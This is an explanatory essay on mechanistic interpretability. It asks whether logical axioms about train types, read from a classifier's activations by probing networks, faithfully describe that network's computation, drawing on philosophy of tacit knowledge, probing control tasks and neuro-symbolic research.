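Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, argued against inferring inner rules from matching behaviour. He imagined two grammars of English, one based on Latin and the other more modern, that classify exactly the same sentences as well formed. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar and boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit every boy's speech, meaning that they describe it truly. But a grammar guides a speaker, in Quine's sense, only if it helps cause his speech, so each grammar guides only the boys who learned it, and neither guides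 native speakers, who learned English without it.

By the same distinction, theories 1 and 2 both fit the type B network almost perfectly, but this doesn't show that either one guides it. Unlike the schoolboys, the network can't state a rule that it learned.

Quine was questioning the linguist Noam Chomsky's view that native speakers unconsciously follow one grammar even when another would generate the same sentences. He asked what evidence could support this view, without dismissing it. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC. Asking native speakers which division is real doesn't help, because linguists themselves don't yet know what the question means. The evidence would have to come from speakers' dispositions beyond accepting or rejecting sentences, such as a readiness to make certain transformations and not others.

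He also answered the appeal to simplicity. If every alternative grammar were hopelessly complicated, linguists could keep choosing the simplest one that fits, and the claim about unconscious rules would add nothing. The claim has content only if different grammars are comparably simple, as Theories 1 and 2 are.

Philosophers have since proposed accounts of what unconscious guidance could be. The experiments in which de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite changed a network's activations test for roughly the kind of dispositions that Quine asked for.

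### Can the theory be true at a higher level?

One may object that the argument demands too much detail. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of describing an information-processing system: what it computes and why, which representations and steps it uses, and how its physical parts carry out those steps. The statement that a cash register adds prices is true whether the register stores numbers in decimal or binary, and it explains why the total doesn't depend on the order of the items. Similarly, "passenger, or both long and freight" may be a true account of what the type B network computes, whatever its units do.

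Two theories of the same network can both be correct if they describe it at different levels. Leite and colleagues presented two theories for the same networks, one about kinds of train and one about wagons, both learned from data by a program. In the theory about wagons, a train is of type B if it has a long passenger car, or if it has at least three wagons and at least two of them carry freight. Each theory agreed with the type B network in more than 97% of cases. Both can be correct because three wagons make a long train and two freight wagons make a freight train.

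The objection shows that the lack of a single unit for LongFreightTrain would not refute theory 1. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that single neurons often don't correspond to functionally meaningful roles, so researchers look for more abstract or distributed components. A pattern across hundreds of units could carry X.

Marr's highest level doesn't distinguish theories 1 and 2, however, because they specify the same function. They differ over which intermediate results lead to the output, and that difference belongs to his middle level. A reader can rightly accept the justification for i₁ as a description of the function, but must then accept the one from theory 2 as well. Reading the justification as a sequence of steps makes it a claim about the middle level, which requires evidence about the network's intermediate results.

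The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a more radical defence. He argues that it is legitimate to treat a chess program as wanting to win if doing so reliably predicts its moves, and that such descriptions pick out real patterns in behaviour. He also accepted that two different descriptions might both work, with no deeper fact to decide between them. In the trains example, theories 1 and 2 would then be equally legitimate. This defence justifies using the axioms for prediction, but it gives up the claim that they reveal one particular computation.

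Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a less permissive view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. This is compatible with the underdetermination argument, under which the type B network can still combine length and freight in a definite way. They also want explanations to be causal and falsifiable, and a justification that comes out the same for three differently built networks meets neither criterion.

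### Is agreement on many pictures evidence?

The type B network matches the ontology on almost all of 10,000 new pictures. A match on ten pictures might be luck, but a match on this many seems to be at least some evidence that the ontology describes the network's computation.

It does count, but only against theories that predict different outputs. Let H₁ be the hypothesis that the network computes type B through X, H₂ the hypothesis that it does so through Y and Z, and E the observed agreement. Bayes' theorem gives

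Pr(H₁ | E) / Pr(H₂ | E) = [Pr(H₁) / Pr(H₂)] × [Pr(E | H₁) / Pr(E | H₂)].

If both hypotheses make the agreement equally likely, the last fraction is 1 and the odds between them don't change. Suppose someone starts by giving H₁ and H₂ a probability of 20% each, and 60% to a crude rule that mislabels one picture in ten. After 10,000 pictures, the crude rule is practically ruled out, and H₁ and H₂ have a probability of 50% each. Another 10,000 pictures would not change those probabilities.

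A theory can give the right output even when the concepts that enter it are wrong. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) concerns systems in which a neural network extracts concepts and a separate layer actually infers the label from them, using fixed background knowledge. Such systems can be confident in the wrong concepts while their labels remain accurate. Under Theory 1, for example, a system trained only on type labels could report every long train as freight and every freight train as long. Its type B labels would all be correct, because L ⊓ F is the same as F ⊓ L. Mapping networks avoid this particular mistake because researchers train them on labels for each concept.

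The odds between H₁ and H₂ could still shift if training tended to produce one arrangement more often than the other. Braun, Grant and Saxe (*Not all solutions are created equal*, 2025) studied a related question in networks simple enough for exact proofs. Their networks have two layers and only multiply and add. The first layer turns an input x into hidden activations h = W₁x, and the second turns these into the output W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations from h to Qh, but every output stays the same because Q⁻¹ cancels Q in the second layer.

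Networks can produce the same outputs with very different hidden activations. Braun and colleagues found weights that perfectly solved a task of placing items in a hierarchy of categories, while the hidden activations, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant. Neither performance on new inputs nor robustness to input noise restricted the hidden activations to patterns that reflect the task. Simulations with nonlinear networks gave similar results.

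Networks whose outputs withstand small random changes to their weights did have to use hidden patterns whose similarities reflect the task. If training favours such networks, their function carries some information about their internal organisation, though a pattern of similarities between inputs is still far from a sequence of logical steps. Testing for this robustness requires changing the network's weights, because showing it more pictures cannot reveal it.

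## Do the theory's concepts belong to the network or to the probe?

Theories 1 and 2 differ on how the type B network combines P, L and F, but both require the network to have these three concepts. The evidence that it does is that mapping networks can read them from its activations. However, a mapping network learns its concept from labels that people supply. If that training created the concept LongTrain and the type B network contains no such concept, then no axiom about long trains can describe the network.

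### Relevance comes from the ontology

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite expected that mapping networks would read concepts relevant to a network's task more accurately than other concepts. Their formal definition of relevance starts from the ontology's TBox, T. A concept C₁ is relevant to a concept C₂ if there is an ABox A, containing only atomic facts and negations of atomic facts, for which three conditions hold, where x is a new individual:

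1. (T, A) ⊭ C₂(x)
2. (T, A ∪ {C₁(x)}) ⊨ C₂(x)
3. (T, A ∪ {C₁(x)}) ⊭ ⊥

The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction. For LongTrain and TypeB, the ABox is {FreightTrain(x)}, from the earlier example of a freight train. Condition 3 is necessary because a contradiction entails everything. Without this condition, almost any concept C₁ would be relevant to type B, since one could put ¬C₁(x) in A and then add C₁(x).

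The definition refers only to adding a concept, but a concept's absence can matter too. For example, a rural train must have no long wagon, and de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite count ∃has.LongWagon among the relevant concepts for type C.

A concept is relevant to a network if it is relevant to the concept that corresponds to the network's output. A type B network whose final unit is stuck at "yes" therefore has the same relevant concepts as one that works. Changing the ontology, however, can change which concepts are relevant. Under theory 2, letting A be {Z(x)} shows that the concept Y (passenger or long) is relevant to TypeB. Theory 1 has no such concept. Relevance is therefore a prediction from the ontology about what a network trained on certain labels will contain, and the activations can contradict it.

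### Eleven concepts in three networks

To test the prediction, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite chose 11 concepts and tried to read each from all three main networks. Seven described whole trains, namely WarTrain, EmptyTrain, PassengerTrain, LongTrain, FreightTrain, RuralTrain and MixedTrain. The other four were whether a train has a freight wagon, a reinforced car, a long wagon or a car with an open roof. Each mapping network was trained on the usual 800 images and tested on a balanced set of 1,000, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The results are averages over 20 repetitions.

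Mapping networks generally predicted relevant concepts most accurately and irrelevant ones least accurately. They predicted reinforced cars better from the type A network, whose task depends on them, than from the other two, and the same was true of RuralTrain and the type C network. They could not predict open roofs, which are irrelevant to every type, with usable accuracy from any of the three networks.

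The failure with open roofs helps show that success with the other concepts was not automatic. Roofs are visible in the pictures, and the mapping networks for them had the same designs and the same amount of training data as the others. So whatever made the other concepts readable must have something to do with the activations.

A comparison with networks trained directly on the images supports this. For the four relevant concepts with the highest accuracy in each main network, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also trained convolutional networks to recognise the concept from the images, choosing among 22 designs. The mapping networks were much smaller but usually more accurate, especially when labelled images were scarce. The main networks had evidently already done some of the processing needed to recognise these concepts. Comparing these results with mapping networks trained on the activations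 of an untrained main network would show how much of that processing came from learning the train types.

The two exceptions were ∃has.LongWagon in the type B network, which was relevant but harder to read, and LongTrain in the type C network, which was irrelevant but readable. The explanation for the first was that long wagons are redundant for type B. The ontology supports this, because long wagons contribute to type B only by making the train a long train or, if they carry passengers, a passenger train. The explanation for LongTrain was the high share of long trains among the type C images.

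Both explanations are reasonable, but each needs its own test, because together they could be used to explain away almost any result. One could call a relevant concept redundant whenever it is hard to read, and attribute the result to the training data whenever an irrelevant concept is easy to read. To test the data explanation, one could train a new type C network on images in which long trains are equally common with and without the type C label, and see whether LongTrain becomes harder to read. To test redundancy, one could look for long wagons in the convolutional layers. The mapping networks read only the fully connected layers that follow, and the network may have used the concept earlier to compute the other two.

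### What the occlusion maps and Input Reduce add

To check whether the mapping networks relied on meaningless correlations among thousands of activations, De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite moved a grey square across the images and mapped how the networks' outputs changed. These occlusion maps were intelligible for 94% of the images, and in two examples they fit the logic of the concepts. In a picture with exactly two freight wagons, the output for FreightTrain, which requires two, changed when the square covered either one. In a picture with two long wagons, the output for ∃has.LongWagon, which requires only one, fell only when the square partly covered both.

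However, the square alters the picture before the main network processes it, so each map describes the main network and the mapping network together. The maps therefore cannot show which of the two networks derived the concept from the wagons' shapes.

Input Reduce, the search procedure that shrank the mapping networks' inputs, bears more directly on that question. It first trains a mapping network on all the activations of the layer nearest the output. It then ranks these inputs by importance, discards the lowest 20% and trains again, recording the smallest set with the best accuracy. When several rounds bring no improvement, it adds the preceding layer's activations to the best set so far and repeats the process. It stops when a layer contributes nothing or no layers are left.

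| Main network | Concept | Inputs kept | Accuracy with all inputs | Accuracy with kept inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A (10,480 inputs) | ∃has.FreightWagon | 453 | 93.7% | 92.6% |
| | WarTrain | 4 | 97.2% | 99.3% |
| | EmptyTrain | 2 | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| | ∃has.ReinforcedCar | 4 | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Type B (10,464 inputs) | ∃has.FreightWagon | 2,374 | 96.8% | 96.3% |
| | PassengerTrain | 1,107 | 94.9% | 94.3% |
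| | LongTrain | 534 | 96.7% | 97.0% |
| | FreightTrain | 1,247 | 95.2% | 94.9% |
| Type C (10,608 inputs) | ∃has.FreightWagon | 519 | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| | RuralTrain | 7 | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| | MixedTrain | 14 | 94.8% | 97.5% |
| | ∃has.LongWagon | 12 | 98.1% | 98.1% |

The procedure kept about 5% of the inputs on average, but this varied between the networks, from about 1% for types A and C to almost 13% for type B.

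A mapping network with only four inputs has little capacity to construct a concept itself. A single unit has five parameters, and the larger design of 10, 5 and 1 units has 111. If a classifier this small can identify war trains with 99.3% accuracy, the four activations must already separate them quite cleanly from other trains. The argument is weaker for the concepts in the justification for i₁. With the 1,247 inputs for FreightTrain, the larger design has more than 12,000 parameters, learned from 800 images.

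The type B network may still have the concept, since a network can represent something by a pattern across many units. Input Reduce also isn't guaranteed to find the smallest possible set.

### Can a probe construct the concept itself?

LongFreightTrain, the intermediate concept X of theory 1, was not one of the 11 concepts. If a researcher trained a mapping network for it, high accuracy would not show that the main network computes it. If one activation is 1 for long trains and another is 1 for freight trains, a single unit in the mapping network can add the two and output "yes" when the sum exceeds 1.5. That unit would identify long freight trains perfectly, whether or not the main network combines length and freight. Given the activations for P and L and a threshold of 0.5, the same unit would output theory 2's concept Y. Mapping networks could therefore read the intermediate concepts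 of both theories from a network that computes neither.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. They used ELMo, a language model that represents each word in a sentence as a list of numbers, and trained probes to read a word's part of speech from this list. For comparison, they made a control task with the same 45 labels. They drew a label at random for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word, so that every "dog" might count as an adverb. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, and a probe can reproduce them only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

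selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was 4.5. A linear probe, which has no hidden layer, scored 97.2% and 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0. The two are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger probe could have memorised most of its answers. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity on parts of speech.

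By these standards the mapping networks are sensibly designed, with at most 10 units in a layer and 800 training images. Their weak point is the number of inputs. Before Input Reduce, even a single unit had over 10,000 weights, far more than the number of training images.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite ran no control task, and shuffling their image labels would not provide a useful one. Random labels work as a control for words because words recur, so a probe that memorises a word's label in training can also score on that word in the test. Each picture of a train is new, so a mapping network trained on shuffled labels would score about 50% on new pictures however flexible it was, and its selectivity would look excellent. A better control would assign random labels to something that recurs, such as each combination of wagon count, load and roof. A mapping network that learned those labels would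 itself be constructing an arbitrary concept from features in the activations.

Other researchers have disputed whether random labels are the right comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can encode the labels given the activations, which accounts for both how accurately a probe reads the labels and how much effort that takes.

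In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that other tests had shown to be highly selective scored 74.48% on the control task, which uses random labels. This was only 19.80 points below its score on parts of speech. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption behind control tasks that activations cannot contain the information needed to predict random labels. If they can, a high control score may reflect information in the activations rather than what the probe itself learned.

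*Refit the Probe* (2026) applied a control task to small models trained on formal problems such as parity (whether a count is odd or even). On parity, probes for the real property were at least 99.97% accurate, while probes trained on labels shuffled between sequences stayed at 50%. This rules out success from label frequencies alone. But shuffled labels follow no rule that could carry over to a new sequence, so the test has the same weakness as shuffling the labels of the trains.

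*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, concludes that when selectivity is low, one cannot tell whether the probe exploited spurious features. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that the concept is missing from the network.

### Readable concepts that the network doesn't use

A mapping network may detect a concept that the original network represents but that has no effect on its output. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) distinguishes two roles of a concept. In its abstractional role, a concept sorts things into those it applies to and those it doesn't. In its functional role, it enables whoever has learned it to perform certain tasks. A mapping network's accuracy is evidence only about the abstractional role.

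*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested whether networks retain properties that cannot help with their task. The networks judged whether one sentence follows from another. In one experiment, every training pair had past-tense main verbs in both sentences, so tense carried no information about the answer. The researchers then trained probes to read tense from the networks' representations of other sentences. For one network design, the probe was 82.79% accurate, compared with 82.93% for a network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Guessing would have given 50%.

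Much of the information about tense came from the networks' initial word embeddings, which are lists of numbers for each word learned earlier from other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random embeddings instead, the two accuracies fell to 63.07% and 63.75%. Tense was still about as readable from the network whose task did not require it as from the network whose task did.

They also built an artificial task in which a network compared the first letters of two strings of a's and b's. They inserted a c, which was irrelevant to the answer, into a randomly chosen half of the strings. Probes could still detect the c well above chance, but representations with fewer units retained less information about it.

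Open roofs play the role of c in the trains experiment, and the mapping networks failed to detect them. The main networks evidently don't preserve every visible detail in a form that small classifiers can read from their last layers. The overall pattern, in which relevant concepts were readable and most irrelevant ones less so, is therefore better evidence that the main networks use the relevant concepts than any single accurate mapping network would be. LongTrain in the type C network shows the limits of that evidence.

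Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probing result can be more meaningful than a positive one. By that reasoning, the failure to read open roofs is better evidence that the networks ignore roofs than the success with LongTrain is evidence that the type B network uses length. Lee and colleagues, whose survey discusses the trains method under probing, also warn that a probe may detect only a correlation.

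### Why correct labels do not fix the concepts

The axioms don't settle what the concepts are, either. A neuro-symbolic predictor infers labels from the concepts it extracts. Under theory 1, a predictor that learned only from type labels could swap the concepts of long train and freight train and still label every train correctly. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of extracting concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts.

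Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give an example with handwritten digits. A system has to learn to recognise digits from two sums, one showing a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, the other a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. The rule of addition is built in, but the individual digits have no labels. The system may take the 4 for a 3, the 5 for a 6, the 3 for a 1 and the 2 for a 4, and still get both labels right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

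Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 ways of reading the four digits fit the labels, and only one is right. Two more examples rule out the other 59. A pair of 5s labeled 10 forces the system to read 5 correctly, and a 5 and a 3 labeled 8 then determine the 3. The original sums determine the 4 and the 2. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) treats such cases as systems of equations, where shortcuts appear when there are too few equations to determine the unknown digits.

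Trained systems do find these solutions. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of predictor on 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs. One of them scored 99.3 out of 100 for its sums and 0.2 for its digits.

More data can help prevent shortcuts, but it is not always enough by itself. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* treats addition with all digit pairs as provably free of shortcuts. In the 2023 experiments, however, between 82.9% and 100% of the systems trained on all pairs took a shortcut when their design allowed one digit to influence the reading of the other, while none did when the design required them to read each digit separately.

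*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the background constraints that let concepts swap places without changing any label. L and F are symmetrical in this way in theory 1. The ontology's axioms about wagons treat them differently, so a system that had to derive both from its wagons would be less free to swap them. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) pursues a similar idea by adding sums such as 0 + 2 = 2 to a small set of rules, on the hypothesis that each added sum eliminates more wrong readings.

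The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues report that this prevented shortcuts in benchmarks of arithmetic and logic but not in one with real driving scenes. Labelling can also take a lot of work, because in the worst case someone has to label every combination of concepts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reduces this work by tying each concept to prototypes, which the system computes from a few labelled examples. According to the overview, this method also worked on the simpler benchmarks but failed on the driving scenes.

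Mapping networks learn from concept labels, so they are not subject to reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense. However, their outputs don't enter the main network, whereas the labelled concepts in a neuro-symbolic predictor determine its output. The mapping networks' labels ensure that "LongTrain" in a justification refers to long trains, but they don't constrain how the type B network reaches its output.

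The extracted facts' agreement with the axioms is also not evidence that the concepts belong to the network. The labels come from the ontology, so any set of accurate classifiers will produce facts that satisfy it. This includes the convolutional networks that de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained directly on the pictures, without a main network.

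## What would it mean for a network to follow an axiom?

Testing whether the type B network follows the axiom LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain requires a definition of following. On the weakest definition, the network only has to behave as if the axiom were true. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, calls this mere conformity.

Explicit knowledge is a much stricter requirement than conformity. A program has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule as a statement and retrieves it when needed, as the reasoner in the trains method does with the ontology. The type B network stores only weights, and no ordinary neural network could follow an axiom if doing so required a stored statement. A useful definition has to require less than explicit knowledge but more than conformity, because the type B network conforms to both theory 1 and theory 2.

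### A language of a hundred sentences

Philosophers of language had looked for such a definition to answer Quine's question about what evidence could show that a speaker is guided by one grammar rather than another that fits equally well. In *Reply: Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge*, Evans (1981) answered the question using a very small language. It has ten names and ten predicates, and each of its 100 sentences combines one name with one predicate. Every sentence with the name *a* is about John, and every sentence with *b* is about Harry. One predicate means "is bald" and another means "is happy".

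Two theories give the correct meaning of every sentence:

- The sentence theory has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. One axiom is that the sentence combining *a* with the predicate for baldness is true if and only if John is bald.
- The word theory has 21 axioms. Ten give the person each name refers to, and ten give the property each predicate stands for. The last is a rule of combination, under which a sentence is true if and only if the person named has the property.

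Both theories entail the same 100 results, so anyone who understands the whole language conforms to both.

Evans tied each axiom to a disposition. A speaker tacitly knows that *a* refers to John if, on hearing *a* with any predicate she understands, she is disposed to judge that the sentence is true if and only if John has the property the predicate expresses. Someone who had memorised all 100 sentences would make the same judgements, so Evans also required the disposition to have a single causal basis, meaning that one state of the speaker is responsible for all ten of her judgements about John. Wright (1986) explains that the form of a theory of meaning therefore has to be sensitive to the causal structure of the physical states, presumably states of the nervous system, that constitute the dispositions.

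This gives the two theories different predictions about what happens when a speaker's understanding changes:

| Change | If the word theory is right | If the sentence theory is right |
|---|---|---|
| Learning: she picks up a new name from two sentences | She understands the other eight sentences with that name without further teaching | She has to learn the other eight one by one |
| Loss: after an injury she no longer understands one sentence with *a* | She also loses other sentences that share its name or its predicate | She may still understand the other 99 |
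| Revision: she finds out that *a* refers to someone else | Her understanding of all ten sentences with *a* changes together | She has to correct ten separate meanings |

These patterns are evidence of a common cause, but they don't prove it, because an injury could destroy ten unrelated states that happened to lie close together in the brain.

The network with a lookup table, which stores a separate answer for each combination of P, L and F, resembles a speaker who fits the sentence theory. Someone could change its answer for trains that are long and freight but not passenger without affecting its answer for trains that are all three.

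### Davies's mirror constraint

The philosopher Martin Davies refined Evans's account in 1987 by comparing whole structures instead of single dispositions. He requires a system's causal structure (which outputs depend on which internal states) to mirror the theory's derivational structure (which results depend on which axioms). Wherever the theory derives several results from the same axiom, the system must have one state or mechanism that helps to cause all the corresponding outputs. Budding quotes Davies's 1990 description of what to look for: "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor".

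Even a small difference between theories can matter under this constraint. A third theory of Evans's language has 20 axioms, compared with the word theory's 21, because it includes the rule of combination in each of the ten predicate axioms. It therefore doesn't require one common mechanism that combines names with predicates in every sentence. Under this theory, a speaker could lose the ability to combine names with "is bald" and keep it for "is happy", whereas under the word theory, damage to the common mechanism would affect all 100 sentences.

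The same constraint applies to theory 1 of type B. A train can be long because it has two long wagons or because it has three wagons of any length, and it may carry its freight in any wagon. Theory 1 derives type B for all these trains through LongFreightTrain. If the network mirrors theory 1, one internal state must contribute to its output for all these trains. A network that recognised each kind of long freight train separately, and sent each result straight to the output, would not meet the constraint.

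### Objections to tacit knowledge

One objection is that "knowledge" is the wrong word. Someone who believes that long freight trains are of type B can use that belief to sort pictures, draw a new train or correct someone else. A state of tacit knowledge typically contributes to only one kind of task, and the person who has it may lack the concepts to express it. Budding acknowledges this dispute but sets it aside, because she is interested in whether such states explain behaviour. The same reply works for the trains, because a faithful justification requires the network to have a certain causal structure, whether or not that structure amounts to knowledge.

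Davies raised a more serious objection himself. In 1990 he set three conditions for tacit knowledge:

- **Semantic description:** the system's inputs and outputs represent something.
- **Causal systematicity:** inputs that share a meaning reach their outputs through a common cause.
- **Syntactic structure:** these inputs also share some physical property that determines how the system processes them.

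He argued that networks with distributed representations fail the last condition. The pattern of activations for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If no property is common to all the patterns, the network may process them in different ways, with no common cause.

Budding replies that the condition is too strict for large language models. These models begin by turning each word into a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She proposes that it is enough for inputs with similar meanings to have similar lists, since this lets the model detect the similarity and steers it towards processing the inputs in similar ways. However, similar lists alone don't guarantee that later layers treat two inputs alike. Budding accepts that this is hard to confirm and relies on experiments that change the models internally.

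The type B network starts from pixels, so it can't rely on similar word meanings. But if a mapping network with a single unit can identify long trains, then a weighted sum of activations is above a threshold for nearly all of them, even if their patterns differ in other ways. Long trains then share a physical property. Davies's condition also requires that property to determine what the network does next, and a mapping network can't establish this by reading activations.

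### Budding's evidence from a language model

Causal systematicity allows an experimental answer to Quine. Suppose a language model completes many prompts about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". If the completions share a cause, changing it should change them all, whereas if the model has memorised each prompt separately, changing one stored answer should leave the others unchanged.

Budding cites as evidence a 2022 study by Meng and colleagues of GPT-J, an early language model. They corrupted the model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them piece by piece to find which ones brought the answer back. These were in certain middle layers. They then changed the weights in those layers so that the model would associate the Eiffel Tower with a new city, such as Rome. The edit usually carried over to paraphrases of the prompt and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged.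 After a similar edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower.

Budding considers this compelling but preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. The edits did not always carry over to paraphrases, and they sometimes changed other facts. Hase and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits where the first step had located the fact. Successfully writing a new fact into a layer is therefore weak evidence that the old fact was stored there. Budding adds that a fact may be spread over several layers and that the same units may take part in unrelated processes. She told Cursor, in *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, that one could write an entire dissertation on how to make sure that such an intervention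 is truly causal.

The Eiffel Tower example is also simpler than the train example. It links one subject to one city, whereas the axiom about long freight trains combines two conditions. To test the axiom, a researcher has to change each condition separately and check whether the network combines them correctly.

### Semantic encoding

Neurosymbolic AI, the field that combines neural networks with logic, has a formal definition of its own. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2022), in *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation*, define what it means for a network N to encode a knowledge base L, which is a set of logical sentences such as a background theory. The definition uses four ingredients:

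- A state x is the list of all the units' activations at one moment. Some units count as visible and the rest as hidden.
- An encoding map i assigns to each state a set of interpretations. An interpretation settles which statements of the language are true. The map may depend only on the visible units.
- X_inf is the set of states that the network settles into or keeps returning to.
- An aggregation function, Agg, combines the sets of interpretations for those states into one set, usually by taking their union or their intersection.

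The interpretations that the network as a whole represents are then

M_N = Agg({i(x) : x ∈ X_inf}).

Let M_L be the set of models of L, meaning the interpretations in which every sentence of L is true. The network is a neural model of L if

∅ ⊂ M_N ⊆ M_L,

so M_N must contain at least one interpretation, and L must be true in all of them. The network is a semantic encoding of L if, in addition, for every knowledge base L′,

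L ⊨ L′ if and only if M_N ⊆ M_L′.

With this second condition, the sentences true throughout M_N are exactly those that follow from L.

One of Odense and d'Avila Garcez's examples has two units, for the statements A and B, where an activation of 1 means true and 0 means false. At each step, each unit starts from 2, subtracts its own previous value and 1.5 times the other unit's previous value, and becomes 1 if the result is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. From any starting point, the network ends up alternating between (0, 0) and (1, 1). These are the two ways of making A ≡ B true, so the network is a semantic encoding of that axiom.

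Now suppose a researcher holds the first unit at 0. The second unit's total is then either 2 or 1, so its value is 1 at every step, although A ≡ B would require 0. If the researcher holds the first unit at 1, the second alternates between 0 and 1, when A ≡ B would require it to stay at 1. The network still encodes the axiom by the formal definition, because the definition covers only the states that the network reaches when nobody interferes.

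Semantic encoding therefore constrains a network's visible states and outputs, but not the mechanism that produces them. It is still stricter than the 2021 definition of a justification. A type B network that always output "yes" would fail, because its output would contradict the axioms for any train that is neither passenger nor long freight. But if someone attached perfect mapping networks for P, L, F and X to an error-free type B network, and counted the mapping networks' outputs as visible units, the enlarged network would be a neural model of theory 1. With further mapping networks for Y and Z, it would be a neural model of theory 2 as well. None of these additions would change the type B output.

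The definition also depends on the encoding map. If any map is allowed, a network with one stable state can encode any knowledge base, because one can assign that state to the models of the knowledge base. Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare this to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who showed that every physical system implements every automaton if one may match their states arbitrarily. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) discusses John Searle's version, in which the wall behind him runs the word processor WordStar. In practice, researchers restrict the map, for example by letting a single unit determine the truth of each basic statement. They still lack a general set of conditions for a suitable map.

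D'Avila Garcez and Odense mention one reply to Searle that requires the parts of the physical system to relate to each other as the parts of the computation do. This requirement is close to Davies's mirror constraint, and adding it to semantic encoding would supply the missing condition on mechanism.

They also allow a network to fit a theory partially. Suppose three output units assign probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 to three statements, and the theory is that the first two are true and the third is false. One measure of fit is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.192. Graded scores suit trained networks, which rarely satisfy a theory exactly, but this score too uses only the values of visible units.

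### A criterion for the long freight axiom

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, call an interpretation of a network faithful if it tracks the network under relevant interventions. A test of faithfulness should check whether the interpretation predicts the particular effect of each intervention. Hornischer and Leitgeb altered 20 units at a time in a network that classified handwritten digits. For nine of the ten digits, they could always change the output from the correct digit to another. Changing the output to one chosen digit, which they note is much harder, worked only about 60% of the time for seven of the ten. So if switching off LongTrain merely disturbs the type B network's output, that is little evidence for the axiom.

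The axiom X ≡ L ⊓ F allows inference in both directions, since L follows from X and X follows from L and F together. But the derivation for the train i₁ goes from L and F to X and then to type B, so a criterion for following the axiom has to specify this order.

Before the test, a researcher must fix which activations represent P, L, F and X, how to switch each concept on or off, and which pictures to use. Otherwise the choice could be adjusted until the axiom fitted, as with an unrestricted encoding map. On those pictures, the network follows the axiom as theory 1 uses it if it meets five conditions:

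1. **Combination.** When the researcher switches L and F to any of their four combinations and lets the later layers recompute, X is present exactly when both L and F are.
2. **Use.** When the researcher switches X and leaves L and F alone, the output changes as TypeB ≡ P ⊔ X requires. It follows X for trains that are not passenger trains and stays at "yes" for those that are.
3. **No bypass.** While the researcher holds X fixed, switching L or F does not change the output.
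4. **Selectivity.** Switching L changes neither F nor P, switching F changes neither L nor P, and switching X changes none of P, L and F.
5. **Common cause.** The same activations and the same way of switching them work for every kind of long freight train, whether it has three short wagons or two long ones.

For i₁, which is long and freight but not passenger, the conditions predict the following:

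| Change inside the network | LongFreightTrain | Output for type B |
|---|---|---|
| None | Present | Yes |
| Switch L off | Absent | No |
| Switch F off | Absent | No |
| Switch X off, leave L and F on | Absent | No |
| Switch L off, hold X on | Present | Yes |
| Switch F off and P on | Absent | Yes |

Combination alone is not enough, because a mapping network for X could combine L and F itself. The conditions on use and bypass exclude this case by requiring X to affect the output and carry the whole effect of L and F.

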